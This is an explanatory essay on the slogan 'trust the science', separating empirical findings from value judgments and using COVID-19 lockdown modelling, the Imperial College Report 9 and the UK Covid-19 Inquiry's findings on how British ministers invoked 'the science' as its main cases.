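# "Trust the science" and the difference between scientific findings and policy choices

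## What the slogan says and what it leaves out

Politicians, campaigners and health officials use the slogans "trust the science" and "follow the science" to urge respect for scientific evidence, and often to defend a particular policy. The slogans became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed schools and businesses and said the science required it. Critics answered that research can show what a lockdown would probably do, but someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the harms. They argued that the slogans hid who had made that decision and why.

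The dispute depends on a distinction between empirical claims and value judgments. An empirical claim is a statement about how the world is or would be, which evidence can support or undermine, such as "closing schools slows the spread of the virus". A value judgment concerns what matters, how much, or who should bear a burden, such as "slowing the virus matters more than a term of lessons". A policy recommendation is a statement that someone ought to do something, and it needs both an empirical claim and a value judgment.

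### From climate strikes to the pandemic

Climate campaigners used this language before the pandemic. In February 2019 Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager whose school strike grew into the Fridays for Future movement, told a European Union committee that her movement's demand was to "unite behind the science" (quoted in *The rhetorical limitations of the #FridaysForFuture movement*, Evensen, 2019). That September she appeared before the US Congress without prepared remarks and submitted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. She asked members to listen to the scientists and then take "real action" (CNN, 2019). According to Eos, she added that these were not her political views or opinions but science.

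The sociologist Simone Rödder studied the documents of three climate movements from 2019. In the University of Hamburg's *Telling the Truth, Uniting Behind the Science*, she writes that the movements treated science as a direct source of the right climate policy. Yet Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion mostly avoided backing specific policies beyond timelines and targets. Evensen, who called the strikers heroes, thought the message could not get them much further. Science can show that burning coal produces some of the worst emissions, but not whether the main duty to cut them falls on the countries that burn coal now, those that burned most of it in the past, or those that mine and export it.

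In 2020 the slogan entered pandemic politics. British ministers were soon claiming to be "following the science", and in the United States the phrase became a sign of party allegiance. According to Keywords' *Science*, an essay on the word, liberals and progressives who had once been critical of drug companies and scientific authority began to say "trust the science", while conservatives urged one another to do their own research. Asked in August 2020 about a second wave, the Democratic candidate Joe Biden said, "I would shut it down. I would listen to the scientists," as CNN's *Biden says he would shut down US to stop coronavirus* (2020) reported. Two months later Donald Trump warned a rally in Nevada that Biden would "listen to the scientists". Snopes' *Did Trump Criticize Biden for Saying He'll 'Listen to the Scientists'?* confirmed that Trump also said listening to them totally would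 have brought on a massive depression. In an interview transcribed by The American Presidency Project, George Stephanopoulos asked Biden the harder question of how he would decide when scientists disagreed with economists.

The best-known remark of this kind came from Anthony Fauci, then Biden's chief medical adviser, in an interview broadcast on 28 November 2021. Republican senators were attacking him, and one wanted him prosecuted. CBS News' *Transcript* (2021) quotes him as saying that such critics were "really criticizing science because I represent science". The remark is easier to defend in context. He was arguing that his opponents had picked a recognisable face because few people would follow an attack on science in general, and he spoke of death threats and the harassment of his family. But earlier in the interview he had said that "one thing we know for sure" was that 70,000 to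 80,000 infections a day was an unacceptable level. The daily count is an empirical claim, but calling it unacceptable is a value judgment, which Fauci presented as knowledge.

### Believing scientists and doing what they recommend

People who say "follow the science" may be asking others to believe well-supported findings, or to do what scientists recommend. The philosopher Matthew Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, argued early in the pandemic that governments claiming to follow the science were asking citizens to do both. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) calls the first epistemic trust and the second recommendation trust. Epistemic trust means believing something because the trusted person says it is so. Recommendation trust means believing that one should do something because the trusted person says one should.

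He illustrates the difference with a 43-year-old patient with breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor describes the available treatments, and she accepts the description without checking it elsewhere. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. She can still believe all the medical facts but doubt the recommendation, because she isn't sure the doctor understands what matters most to her.

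The same gap affects how a lay person can check an expert. Bennett considers four tests proposed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson: the expert's credentials, honesty and willingness to answer objections, and the agreement of other experts. He accepts them as workable guides to whom to believe, but they do not show whether the expert shares one's priorities. For people whose community has long been shut out of expert institutions, agreement among the experts may even be a sign that the experts' priorities differ from their own.

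There is a good case for the slogan as a request for belief. Public Health Post's *Follow the Science* traces the American phrase to a feeling that the president and other politicians were promoting quack therapies, including ivermectin and bleach, and flirting with denial of the disease. In that setting, "follow the science" expressed confidence in evidence. It also carried some practical advice, but the value behind that advice could go unstated because hardly anyone wants to poison themselves. The difficulty starts when a speaker treats "schools should close" as being as certain as "bleach does not cure COVID-19", because people can accept all the same findings and still reject school closures. *Follow the Science* is sympathetic to the slogan's origins but calls for it to disappear because it suggested a straight line from science to action.

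### From "is" to "ought"

The philosophical point behind the complaint comes from David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without explanation, switch to what ought to be. An "ought" expresses something new, so purely factual premises cannot entail it. Miller applied this to the pandemic in *We can't just follow the science*, arguing that a policy decision must appeal, at least implicitly, to some value judgment.

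An argument from England in December 2021 shows where the value judgments enter. The Omicron variant was spreading, and the government had in place a package of moderate measures known as Plan B, which included masks and working from home. The case for going further can be set out like this:

1. Omicron infections in England are doubling about every two days. *(Empirical)*
2. Under Plan B alone, hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 a day. *(Empirical)*
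3. Admissions on that scale would probably put more pressure on the National Health Service than it could sustain. *(Empirical)*
4. Early and stringent restrictions would lower the peak. *(Empirical)*
5. The restrictions would cost people income, schooling and time with their families. *(Empirical)*
6. Sparing the health service that pressure matters more than avoiding those losses. *(Evaluative)*
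7. It is fair to ask the people who would lose most to bear the loss. *(Evaluative)*
8. Therefore the government ought to impose early and stringent restrictions. *(Policy recommendation)*

The doubling time comes from *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021), from a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gave the UK government scientific advice during the pandemic. The range for admissions comes from a modellers' consensus in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. This range is a scenario, meaning a modelled estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions. The modellers were unsure of several assumptions, including how severe Omicron was and how well vaccines worked against it, and their range for deaths at the peak was 600 to 6,000 a day.

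Someone could therefore reject the conclusion on empirical grounds, by arguing that Omicron was mild and the true figures would fall at or below the bottom of the range. More evidence could settle that disagreement. But someone could also accept every empirical premise and deny that relief for hospitals was worth another winter of closures. That person would not be contradicting any finding, and even if they were wrong, more data on the virus would not show it.

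The premises don't fit their labels neatly. How much pressure a health service can "sustain" depends partly on what standard of care people will tolerate. The harm restrictions do also depends on politics. Cardiff University's *Following the science* (2020) points out that mortality rose with unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, but the size of the rise varied with a country's health spending and whether it had universal healthcare. An estimate of the harm a lockdown would do through recession therefore depends on an assumption about what the government will do for the unemployed.

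SAGE itself was careful in moving from findings to recommendations. *SAGE 98 minutes* (2021) record its advice that decision makers would need to consider measures urgently "if the aim is" to make unsustainable pressure on the health service less likely. The condition leaves the value judgments to ministers.

Hume's point still leaves policy arguments dependent on evidence. If restrictions would not have lowered the peak, the argument above would have failed regardless of anyone's values. His point also does not make value judgments arbitrary. Miller defends mask and vaccine mandates by stating a value, that individuals should not be free to expose others to avoidable risks of infection and death, so readers who disagree can see what to dispute.

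### The same variant, different policies

Governments facing Omicron that December made very different choices. The Netherlands went into lockdown on 19 December, closing non-essential shops, restaurants, cinemas and most education, and limiting households to two adult or teenage visitors a day, or four on the main holidays. DW's *Coronavirus digest* (2021) reported the same day that Germany's health minister had ruled out a lockdown before Christmas. France asked people to avoid large gatherings but did not impose a new lockdown, according to Fortune (2021). Within the United Kingdom, Boris Johnson told people in England that there would be no new rules before Christmas, while Scotland cancelled its New Year parties and Wales and Northern Ireland brought in their own rules, according to The National's *What restrictions will Britain face over the Christmas holidays?* (2021). The Biden administration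 decided against European-style lockdowns and vaccine passports.

Miller takes this to show that science alone cannot determine policy, since the authorities had the same evidence and chose differently. The comparison is suggestive but not a clean experiment, because the authorities shared evidence about the variant but faced different local circumstances. The Dutch government did not expect to finish offering boosters to all eligible adults until the second half of January, and a country with more boosted people or more spare hospital beds could have shared Dutch priorities and still stayed open. The contrast within the United Kingdom is stronger evidence, because the four governments faced the same wave with similar health services and much the same scientific advice, although their budgets and powers differed. The comparison does rule out the idea that findings about Omicron dictated one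 policy everywhere.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Slowing the spread of the Omicron variant* (2021) gives both scientific findings and a value judgment as reasons for its policy. It acknowledges that many factors were uncertain, cites calculations that existing measures would not keep the pressure on healthcare manageable, and states its goal: "We all want hospital and GP care to be available when we need it." No doubt everyone shared that goal, but people disagreed about whether it outweighed the harm of closing schools and shops, and the statement does not explain why it did.

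### Mills's charge

The science-policy scholar M. Anthony Mills made the most developed case against the slogan in *Unmasking Scientific Expertise* (2021). He argued that people who present policies as following inevitably from "the science" give political decisions a "veneer of objectivity". Presenting policies this way gives experts an indispensable place in politics, gives politicians someone to blame, and lets citizens on either side regard their opponents as irrational rather than as people with other priorities.

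Mills's main example is masks. In March 2020 Fauci told Americans not to walk around in them, and a few weeks later the government recommended face coverings for everyone. Fauci attributed the change to new data. Mills accepts that the evidence had grown but calls the explanation misleading, since Japan and China had not waited for new studies. Fauci had also given another reason: officials feared that the public would hoard masks while health workers were short of them. That reason includes a judgment, which may well have been right, about who should have scarce equipment first. Mills does not object to experts making such judgments, provided they are open about it.

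The essay relies on argument and examples, and it does not measure how often disputes over values pass for disputes over science. One of the philosophers who replied to Mills in *A Veneer of Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, listed seven explanations for pandemic disagreements among experts, including policy conflicts presented as scientific ones, ordinary uncertainty, hurried research, and experts straying outside their fields. The explanation that fits has to be worked out case by case.

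Another reply connected Mills's charge to the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The ideal allows values to guide what scientists study and what governments do with the results, so it is compatible with Hume's point, which concerns the step from findings to action. *COVID-19 and the Authority of Science* (2023) relies on both. It argues that science has authority among people of different politics because it takes no position on whether to respect life or promote freedom, and that experts who mix such positions into statements of fact weaken that authority. Philosophers who reject the ideal cite inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when each error has its own consequences.

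Technocracy is rule by experts, or rule in which expert judgment replaces political choice. The same reply, citing the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff, explains how the two ideas support each other: if the science behind a regulatory agency's decisions is free of values, the decisions can seem to stand above party politics. Trump's warning about Biden was in effect an accusation of technocracy. But a politician can say "follow the science" and still make every important choice personally, which looks to the public like rule by experts. Mills proposes arguing about the values openly, but a colleague of his pointed out in the same exchange that the first side to admit it is making a political choice invites its opponents to call it "political" and congratulate themselves on being scientific.

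## The Imperial College model and the March 2020 lockdown

On 16 March 2020, a week before Boris Johnson announced a national lockdown, a team at Imperial College London published a modelling study that helped change British policy. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in Great Britain and the United States under different government responses. SAGE was revising its advice at the same time, so the study was not the only influence on ministers.

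The team compared two strategies that differ in their effect on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppression means bringing R below 1, so that cases fall. Few people then become immune, so the measures have to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine arrives, which the team thought could take 18 months or more. Mitigation means lowering R but leaving it above 1. The virus still spreads, but more slowly and with a lower peak, and the epidemic ends when enough people have become immune.

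### What the team modelled

The team adapted a computer model that epidemiologists had built for pandemic influenza. It simulated a population whose members lived in households, attended schools and went to work in patterns drawn from census and other data. An infected person could pass the virus to others in those places or through random contact in the community.

The team took its main inputs from early data. It assumed from the epidemic's growth in Wuhan that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, ranging from 0.002% of children under ten to 9.3% of people over 80. It also assumed that about 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and that 30% of those would need critical care. Based on clinicians' opinion, it assumed that half the patients in critical care would die.

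The team then added measures alone and in combination: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. They also had to assume how far people would comply, such as half of households complying with quarantine. The results for Great Britain, with an initial R of 2.4, were as follows.

| Response | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care | How long the measures last |
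|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity | – |
| Best mitigation (isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s) | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | Three months, or four for over-70s |
| Suppression (isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone, school and university closures) | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity | General distancing in force for 71% to 78% of the time |

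For the United States, the team estimated 2.2 million deaths with no response and 1.1 to 1.2 million under the best mitigation. The figures for an unchecked or mitigated epidemic excluded the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals could not treat everyone.

### The arithmetic

Much of this can be reproduced by hand. At the start nobody is immune, and each infected person infects 2.4 others. Once a share *p* of the population is immune, that share of would-be infections fails, and each infected person infects only 2.4 × (1 − *p*) others. The epidemic stops growing when that number falls to 1:

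2.4 × (1 − *p*) = 1, so *p* = 1 − 1/2.4 ≈ 0.58

The herd immunity threshold is therefore 58%, but 81% of the population caught the virus in the simulation. An epidemic is near its peak when it reaches the threshold, so many people are infectious then. Each infects slightly less than one other person on average, but those infections add up while the epidemic dies down. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share *z* who have caught the virus by the end satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−2.4*z*), which gives 88%. One would expect a lower figure from a simulation in which people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, many of whom have already had the virus.

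The United Kingdom has about 68 million people, so the death toll comes to roughly:

68 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 496,000

This is close to the team's 510,000. Great Britain has slightly fewer people than the United Kingdom because it excludes Northern Ireland, and the 0.9% fatality rate is rounded. The team also gave that rate a 95% credible interval of 0.4% to 1.4%, for which the same calculation gives 220,000 to 770,000 deaths. The team found that the policies' relative effectiveness changed little when they varied the fatality rate between 0.25% and 1%. But someone deciding whether a policy's benefits outweigh its downsides also needs the absolute number of deaths.

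The arithmetic also explains why mitigation failed to protect hospitals. If 4.4% of 55 million infected people need hospital treatment and 30% of those need critical care, about 730,000 people need a critical care bed. The team assumed that each would occupy a bed for ten days. Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds, so treating everyone would take four years even if patients arrived at a steady rate. Mitigation would reduce the number of patients, but not by nearly enough to treat them all within a single short epidemic.

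The team had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, because an empirical estimate had changed. Experience in Italy and the UK had led them to double the earlier planning estimates of demand for intensive care, and the National Health Service had become more certain of how many beds it could add.

### "The only viable strategy"

Near the start of the study, the team wrote, "We do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy here." They added that there was no easy decision and that suppression carried enormous social and economic costs. Twelve pages later, they concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time" and that countries such as the UK would need to adopt the necessary measures imminently.

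Mitigation was unviable only in the sense that its results were unacceptable. It was easier to carry out than suppression because it required less of people and for a shorter time. The team warned that no government had tried anything as disruptive as suppression for so long, and that it might not work in the long term. The conclusion that mitigation was unviable therefore needs the value premise that a country that can prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths and the collapse of its hospitals ought to do so, despite the burdens of prevention.

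Many people would accept that premise, but it doesn't specify how much cost is acceptable. People who believe in preventing such an outcome at any cost don't need an economic estimate, though few would believe that about restrictions of unlimited length. Judging that suppression was worth its cost requires some idea of how large the cost was, which the team had left out.

The team could have given ministers the same information by writing that, of the strategies they had examined, only suppression would keep critical care within capacity. Ministers would then have had to decide how much that mattered. SPI-M-O (2020), the modelling group that reported to SAGE, came closer to this in a note that October. They called none of their scenarios palatable, listed the benefits and drawbacks of each, and wrote, "We do not advocate for any of these scenarios."

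Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, later defended a similar division of labour. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he wrote that scientists should advise on the effects of policies but not use their position to campaign for particular ones, because they have "no more democratic right to determine policy than any other citizen". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, asked him whether he had a recommended option based on science alone. He replied that it would depend on the government's objectives or red lines. He accepted that the distinction had sometimes blurred, but said he did not think he had crossed into saying "We need to do this now". That view is hard to reconcile with his team's statement that Britain would need to adopt suppression measures imminently.

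The modellers were not entirely to blame. In *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025) found that advisers had struggled because the government had not clearly stated its objectives and red lines. This also held back work on lockdowns. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that his colleagues had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because they were unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

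### Scenarios and forecasts

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario, not a forecast of what was expected to happen. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that the government would impose no controls and that people would not change their behaviour voluntarily, a situation they called unlikely. Hallett says that a forecast answers a "what will" question, such as how many cases there will be next week, while a scenario answers a "what if" question.

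A forecast is wrong if the predicted cases do not appear, but a scenario is wrong only if its conditions come true and the predicted result does not follow. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), over 230,000 people in the UK had by then died with COVID-19 on their death certificates. That is less than half of the scenario's 510,000 deaths, but it does not refute the scenario, because people had changed their behaviour, governments had imposed lockdowns and vaccines had arrived. For the same reason, the death toll cannot confirm the scenario either, so confidence in it has to come from the quality of the inputs and the model.

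The distinction became politically important in autumn 2020. Governments prepare for emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst they think could realistically happen. In *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (July 2020), SPI-M-O's modellers chose an Imperial scenario for this purpose, partly because it was more pessimistic than the others. In that scenario, new measures failed to control a second wave. Such a scenario helps a health service decide how many beds to prepare, but it is a poor guide to what will probably happen.

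However, the government's worst-case planning scenario was sometimes close to what happened. On 20 September, Angela McLean warned on behalf of the modellers that the epidemic would exceed that scenario within days without immediate action. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published the slides containing her warning.

On 31 October, when the government announced a second lockdown for England, its advisers presented a slide of possible winter deaths. The slide's title, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, described the curves as "winter scenarios from early working analysis" and as daily deaths "if no changes in policy or behaviour". SPI-M (2020), SPI-M-O's parent committee, wrote in the accompanying paper that this early October work pointed to about 2,000 deaths a day and a peak in December if policy did not change. The committee warned that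 modelling over such long periods was useful only as a set of scenarios.

Hallett found that the government had used draft worst-case scenarios to help make its public case for the lockdown, and that people often mistook scenarios for forecasts. When deaths did not match the supposed predictions, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers.

The slide's title stated its conditions, but the slide was still weak support for a lockdown. The benefit of a lockdown is the difference between what would happen with it and without it, and without it people would still have reacted to rising deaths. Steven Riley, another Imperial epidemiologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that transmission falls when people see a risk and change their behaviour, whether or not the government has ordered them to. Comparing a lockdown with a winter in which nobody reacts therefore exaggerates its benefit.

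The UK government had more suitable evidence in the same presentation. *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) includes projections of deaths and hospital demand over the next six weeks, which were much closer to forecasts. Officials later corrected an error in the ranges on two of the plots and said it did not affect the conclusions.

### Did governments have enough evidence?

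In May 2020, the philosophers Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, accepted that a lockdown could be justified in theory but argued that governments had not met the burden of justification for the spring lockdowns. They compared lockdowns with criminal punishment. A state may not imprison a defendant without good evidence of guilt, and a lockdown takes basic liberties from everyone. They argued that governments therefore needed strong evidence but had poor data and flawed models.

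In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), the philosophers concede that refusing to lock down was also dangerous. They thought the evidence was too poor for a utilitarian, who simply compares the consequences, to justify either staying open or closing. But they argue from an openly stated value premise, that liberals treat freedom as the default. In their view, the side that wants to restrict freedom therefore has to justify doing so, and a greater restriction needs a stronger justification.

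Their argument also needs the empirical premise that the evidence was poor. van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, attacked that premise and left the required standard of evidence largely aside. They disputed several claims:

- **The fatality rate.** Brennan and colleagues criticised early estimates from the World Health Organization of up to 3.4%. That was the share of reported cases who had died. The Imperial team used 0.9% of all infections, which later research supported.
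- **Demand for critical care.** Brennan and colleagues said the Imperial model had overestimated it. Van Basshuysen and White picked the projection whose conditions most resembled what Britain did, which gave a peak of 4,000 beds. At the April peak, patients occupied about 3,900 in England alone.
- **Bias among modellers.** Brennan and colleagues argued that epidemiologists have more to lose from underpredicting deaths than from overpredicting them. As an example, they said Ferguson's group had predicted about 136,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease. The group had in fact given a range of 63 to 136,000.
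- **The effect of lockdowns.** Brennan and colleagues said no peer-reviewed paper showed that universal lockdowns worked against any epidemic. Van Basshuysen and White answered that peer-reviewed studies reporting reduced transmission were already available by early May 2020.
- **Deaths from layoffs.** Brennan and colleagues suggested that these might already be in the same ballpark as deaths from the virus in the United States. Their source was a LinkedIn article whose grimmest scenario put layoff deaths at 63% of projected COVID-19 deaths, and assumed 47 million unemployed. Unemployment peaked at about 23 million.

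All of these are empirical questions, although weighing the risks of overpredicting and underpredicting also involves values. Van Basshuysen and White have the stronger case on nearly all of them. Their comparison of critical care beds is a good way to test a scenario because they chose the projection by its conditions, not its result, but it covers only the first peak. The same projection gave 34,000 deaths over two years, far below the eventual toll, although the government did not keep to the modelled policy of switching restrictions on and off.

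These corrections are less decisive about the original decision in March. Van Basshuysen and White show which lockdown studies were available by early May, but not which ones governments could have read in mid-March, so those studies bear mainly on the further charge that governments continued lockdowns without enough evidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reported the conclusion that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives, but this came years too late to inform the decision. In March, governments could draw on China's experience. Ferguson and colleagues noted that several studies had estimated that restrictions there brought R below 1. The bed projection's accuracy also became clear only in April. It counts against the claim that the model was too pessimistic, but a projection from weak data can be right by luck.

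Brennan and colleagues replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* that their critics had misread them. They had argued that governments failed to meet their burden, and had expressly declined to argue that less stringent policies were better justified. Van Basshuysen and White (2021) answered in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* that they had not been defending lockdowns either, and had only meant to show that the philosophers' argument rested on false claims. Neither pair of papers establishes whether the lockdowns were right.

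The philosophers' reply also included new evidence that the Imperial model was too pessimistic. They took Florida's share of the 2.2 million American deaths, 6.7% or about 147,000, as the model's prediction for a state with lenient policies. Van Basshuysen and White pointed out that the 2.2 million came from a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour at all, so it was not a forecast for Florida, where people did. The philosophers' figure for Sweden came from a different Imperial report, which used a different model.

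The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts people's freedom. Van Basshuysen and White discuss this briefly, citing the political philosopher Tom Sorell's view that emergencies leave no time to gather evidence to the usual standard. How much harm waiting does is partly an empirical question. If each infected person infects 2.4 others about 6.5 days later, infections double roughly every five days, so a government that waits ten days for better data faces about four times as many. But people who accept that figure can still disagree about whether a government with weak evidence should act at once or leave people free until it knows more.

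## British ministers' claim to be "following the science"

British ministers had to make that choice in March 2020, and they publicly explained it by saying they were "following the science". Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that they used some version of the phrase at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. The Open University's *Coronavirus, the Johnson Government and the 'Deference-to-Science'* describes a press conference that March at which Boris Johnson continually deferred to "the science" while standing between Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, and Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, told the Inquiry that this arrangement added to the misunderstanding because nobody stood beside the ministers to represent any other kind of evidence.

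The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own health policy. Northern Ireland's ministers came closest to the language used in London. Arlene Foster, the First Minister, described following the science as "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon used the phrase occasionally but grew uncomfortable with it. She told the public on 23 April 2020 that "the science will never be exact" and that her government would also have to make careful judgements. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, tried to say that science "informed" his decisions, although Welsh ministers also described decisions as "based on" scientific evidence. Hallett concluded that the Scottish and Welsh governments used the phrase less often, but she gives no count to compare with the 15 press conferences in London.

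### How SAGE produced its advice

SAGE had no permanent members. Vallance and Whitty invited experts according to the questions being discussed, and the group met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Subgroups of modellers and behavioural scientists sent it their work. Vallance and Whitty then took SAGE's advice to ministers, often directly after its meetings, according to the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser.

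SAGE's minutes were short statements of consensus that did not record who had said what. The format came from a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty said that SAGE aimed to give a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it. But Hallett found that SAGE only occasionally stated how confident it was and that it left minority opinions out of the minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on the modelling subgroup, warned that presenting a single view would give ministers too few options and steer their decisions. Having a single statement also made the slogan easier to use, because ministers could call that statement "the science".

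Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus approach. He thought a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's judgement instead of a view that many experts had tested. Vallance and Whitty also described the range of opinion in person. Hallett accepted that the approach had worked on balance. She recommended that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain its uncertainty, and that advisers offer ministers several options.

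Advisers often didn't know what ministers wanted. *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?* draws on 93 interviews with ten advisers. One said in April 2020 that policy makers would ask scientists what to do, scientists would ask what the policy makers wanted to achieve, and the conversation would go round in circles. Another described sending back requests that were really policy questions. Advisers also received little feedback. James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioural subgroup, told the Inquiry that the subgroup's advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

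The public knew even less, because governments had by convention kept SAGE's minutes secret until an emergency was over. Vallance pushed for earlier publication, and the government released a first batch of papers on 20 March 2020. It published the names of participants who had agreed to be named on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. In the month when ministers used the slogan at half their press conferences, nobody outside government could read the minutes to check what advice ministers were following.

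### The missing economic advice

SAGE did not assess the economic effects of the virus or of restrictions. That was the Treasury's job, and the government set up no economic equivalent of SAGE. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had modelled the effects of some individual measures, such as how school closures would affect parents' ability to work. It had not estimated how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. The Treasury doubted that anyone could reliably estimate what would happen to the economy if the government let the virus spread.

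That gap mattered in September 2020, when scientists proposed a "circuit breaker", a short planned lockdown. A briefing paper for the Chancellor called the economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse what rising infections would do to the economy without a circuit breaker. A reader could therefore blame the lockdown for losses that the epidemic would have caused anyway. The October slide of winter deaths, by contrast, exaggerated a lockdown's benefit. That month Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

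The science writer Philip Ball argued that there was never a real choice between saving lives and saving the economy. In *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* (2021), he pointed out that the countries with the lowest death rates also tended to suffer the least economic damage. His argument is an empirical claim that this pattern does not prove, since good contact tracing or an isolated location could have protected both lives and jobs. A public body of economists could have examined the question while ministers were still deciding.

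Officials discussed creating an economic SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the necessary expertise. Hallett concluded that their confidence was misplaced. Wales set up a socio-economic subgroup of its scientific advisory group, and Scotland adopted a framework for weighing economic and social harms alongside harms to health. Even so, she found little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations.

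Even with better estimates, ministers would have had to decide how many lost jobs to accept in order to prevent deaths. *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?* likewise separates gathering economic evidence from weighing economic concerns against others. Its interviewees and witnesses disagreed about keeping economic advice secret. One adviser complained that SAGE laid out its evidence openly and the Treasury then consulted "their secret book". Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told MPs that officials should be able to write economic assessments for ministers without expecting them to be published soon. As a result, the public could eventually read the advice about infections but not the advice about costs, which made science look like the only consideration.

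### What the Inquiry found

In November 2025, Hallett concluded that the slogan had blurred the boundary between scientific advice and policy, and so obscured ministers' accountability for their decisions. Whitty had told her that the idea of following the science was a misunderstanding and potentially misleading, because ministers were also, rightly, considering economic, social and political matters. Vallance thought ministers had meant to show they were listening to the evidence, but said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy".

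Johnson's own evidence makes the government's use of the phrase harder to defend. He said he had realised after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020 that there were "limits to the mantra", because many decisions would involve moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. The conversation took place more than two weeks before the first of the 30 press conferences.

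SAGE reached its consensus through debate and expected to revise it as evidence came in, but the phrase also suggested that scientists held a single, settled view. This made it harder for a minister who had attributed a policy to "the science" to explain why the policy had changed. The phrase left unclear which findings ministers had relied on.

Two witnesses defended the claim. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had offered advice, which politicians had considered before taking a decision. That is a good answer to the charge of technocracy, but it doesn't address the fact that the public heard about the advice and not about how politicians had considered it. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, said, "It was true to say that we were following the science." He had a point about the early weeks. Hancock likewise told MPs that the government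 had followed the scientific advice in early March, though he came to prefer "guided by the science" because at other times it had not. But even when the claim was true, it didn't explain why ministers thought the benefits of their decisions outweighed the drawbacks.

The Government Office for Science gave the Inquiry several examples of decisions that ministers could not have attributed to science:

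- **The two-metre rule.** In June 2020, SAGE advised that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. The government relaxed the rule anyway and published a review that acknowledged the higher risk and cited the severe cost to businesses of keeping it.
- **Eat Out to Help Out.** Ministers announced this discount on restaurant meals in July 2020 without telling SAGE or asking its advice.
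- **The tier system.** In October 2020, Vallance warned that a proposed system of local restrictions would probably see cases go on rising. Ministers introduced it.

Ministers were entitled to make all of these decisions. For the two-metre rule, they also published both the finding and the competing consideration, as critics of the slogan ask.

Hallett added that the slogan might have contributed to the abuse of scientists, which was serious enough that Whitty needed police protection for nine months. She did not trace any particular attack to the slogan. She suggested "informed by the science" as a better phrase, but admitted that it still leaves out the other factors ministers have to balance.

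The UK Government (2026) responded that March to the Inquiry's 19 formal recommendations. Neither the recommendations nor the response addressed the slogan or an economic SAGE. Hallett had recommended that governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice during an emergency. The government said it would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but that "the government of the day" should assess the risks of sharing technical advice. It made no specific commitment to publish economic advice.

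### Normatively light and heavy advice

Ministers were not alone in blurring the line between advice and policy. In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examined how SAGE worded its advice in the weeks before the first lockdown. Birch calls advice normatively light if it says what each option would do without endorsing any ("if you want to slow the virus, closing schools would help"), and normatively heavy if it endorses a course of action ("close the schools"). Light advice still involves some values, since advisers have to choose which options to mention.

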